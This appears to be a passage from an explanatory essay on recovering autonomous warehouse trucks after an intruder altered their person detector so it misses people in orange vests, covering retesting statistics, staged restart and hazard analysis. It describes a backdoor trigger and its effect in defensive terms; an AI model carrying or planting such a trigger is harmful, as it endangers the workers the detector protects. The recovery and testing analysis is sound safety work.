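The team cannot keep even part of the evidence, because nobody can tell from altered weights how a model will behave. The team knows that the altered detector misses people in orange vests, but it cannot conclude that the detector still recognises everyone else.

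Restoring the tested model can restore the evidence as well. How much of it returns depends on what goes back on the trucks.

| What goes back on the trucks | What the old results still support | Further testing |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model, with the same settings and surrounding software | The original miss rate | A short check of the camera and brakes on each truck |
| The tested model with patched software around it | The miss rate, once someone shows that the patch does not affect detection | Replay the recorded encounters and compare every output, then check the camera and brakes |
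| A retrained model | Nothing about the new model's miss rate | The full test again, with extra tests for the attack |

The case in the second row is probably the most common, because the team has to patch the weakness that let the intruder in. A patch to the truck's main computer might change the size or timing of the pictures that reach the detector. If the developers kept the original recordings, they can run them through the patched system and look for differences. Replaying recordings is much cheaper than arranging new encounters, but it does not test the camera.

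The third row applies if no trustworthy copy exists or the original training data were poisoned. Adelard expects that changing any input to the training process will require complete revalidation, since even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. Retraining on the same pictures therefore does not recreate the tested model.

### How much retesting is enough

A small test can expose the altered model, but it cannot show that a replacement is within the limit. In 150 random encounters, a model that misses 2 per cent of people has about a 95 per cent chance of missing at least one. But a model that misses 1 person in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, has an 86 per cent chance of missing no one in the same test.

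The altered model may pass a test with a perfect score if no one in the test wears an orange vest. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, recommends testing revised or replacement systems extensively, with particular attention to the harms from the known incident. The team should therefore add many encounters with contractors to the random sample, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimated miss rate. It should also test other clothing, in case the intruder chose more than one trigger.

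Testers can also search for failures deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* simulated the factory robot and a person, and trained the simulated person to find walking routes that led to collisions. It excluded collisions where the person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since neither shows a fault in the robot. The warehouse could use this method to check the trucks' braking and steering after a patch, but it would reveal little about the camera model unless the simulated images closely resembled real ones.

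Repeating the full test of 30,000 encounters takes about 63 working days, at one staged encounter a minute for eight hours a day. The owner may not want to keep 20 trucks idle for three months, and OT Security Notes warns that pressure to resume production can lead to an incomplete recovery.

The warehouse could instead reopen with a weaker claim and stricter limits. About 3,000 encounters without a miss, which take just over six days, support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same 95 per cent confidence. With 50,000 encounters a year this would give

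50,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.05 dangerous events a year,

which exceeds the owner's limit. If the warehouse keeps most people out of the trucks' aisles and cuts the encounters to 5,000 a year, the figure returns to 0.005. Barriers and separate walkways then do part of the detector's job until the full test is complete. This works only if people respect the barriers, so the warehouse has to count encounters as well as predict them.

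### Returning to service

Before the first truck moves, the teams go through the table of assumptions and replace each suspended claim with current evidence. IAPP recommends measuring and documenting the repaired model's performance before it returns to production. The new record should include the approved model's fingerprint, its settings and the version of the surrounding software. The update may also bring legal duties if it counts as a substantial modification.

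The team can then restart the trucks in stages. In one of the NIST scenarios, maintenance staff run standard equipment tests, then operators, engineers and security analysts watch the restart until the person in command is satisfied. The line stays disconnected from the company's office network until the investigators have finished with the affected computers. The warehouse could begin with one truck in a closed aisle, test its scanner and detector with a dummy in an orange vest, and add trucks over several days.

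A few days without the scanners stopping a truck for a person are weak evidence that the detector meets its target. With the restored model, such stops should happen only about once in ten weeks, so a week without one is likely even if the detector misses several times as many people as its target allows. If the altered model returned, there would soon be several stops a day. Watching the restart is therefore a good way to detect a repeated attack, but the full test is still needed.

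### Did the hazards stay the same?

In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that security leaves the hazards unchanged but may alter how likely they are to cause accidents. The warehouse offers a test of this view, because a compromise there might introduce a new cause, a new combination of failures or a new hazard. A new cause leads to a listed hazard by a route that the analysis left out. In a new combination, protections that the analysis treated as independent fail together. A new hazard is a dangerous state that nothing on the list would have led engineers to protect against.

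The altered detector is a new cause of an existing hazard, so the 2013 view is correct here. The original analysis already included a truck that fails to stop for a person, and the scanner was there to deal with it. The expected number of dangerous events rose 200-fold, from 0.005 to 1 a year.

Disabling the scanners too would have produced a new combination of failures. The analysis included both failures but multiplied their probabilities, which treats them as independent. *The Connection Between Cybersecurity and Safety* notes that a single cyber threat may defeat several layers of protection at once, and the 2013 paper warned that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. The hazard is still a truck that fails to stop, so the 2013 view that "the hazards remain the same" is literally true. But the risk is now 200,000 times the original figure,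 and an engineer who took that view as a reason to leave the hazard analysis unchanged would be badly wrong.

The fleet also has hazards that were not on the original list. Suppose the warehouse has an upper floor that can bear 35 tonnes, and a loaded truck weighs 5 tonnes. Normally, three trucks are up there at once. An intruder who controls the server that assigns routes could send eight, weighing 40 tonnes in total. The floor could collapse even if every truck drove at the correct speed and stopped for anyone in its path, and all six assumptions in the table were true.

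A software fault might also send eight trucks upstairs, so the attack did not create this hazard, and the original list can fairly be criticised for leaving it out. In principle, a complete list of dangerous states would not depend on whether accidents or attackers cause them. But engineers list only situations they consider credible, and eight trucks gathering on one floor by accident may not seem credible. An attacker can arrange it on purpose, so the engineers have to reconsider what they left out.

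The 2013 example was a single device, such as an infusion pump, for which the dangerous outputs are fairly easy to list. Twenty trucks under one server can form dangerous arrangements that no single truck can. Bloomfield and colleagues allowed for such surprises by distinguishing resilience to the threats a system is designed to withstand from resilience to other threats, including some that nobody has thought of. In their later guidance for autonomous vehicles, they also recognise that security can change where engineers should draw the system's boundary and which other systems could affect its safety.

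Monday's attack produced a new cause of a known hazard. It did not produce the new combination, because the scanners kept working and the intruder never changed the routes. But the response, which stopped all the trucks at once, blocked a fire exit, a hazard missing from the original case.

The later guidance calls for a review of the hazard analysis when someone updates a safety-related component or learns of a new threat, and both have now happened. The safety team should extend the analysis to the whole fleet, including the route server, and add the blocked exit and the overloaded floor to the list of hazards. A better detector would not help with either hazard. Posts in front of the fire exits would keep the trucks from stopping there, and a gate on the ramp, with its own counter and no network connection, could block the eighth truck.
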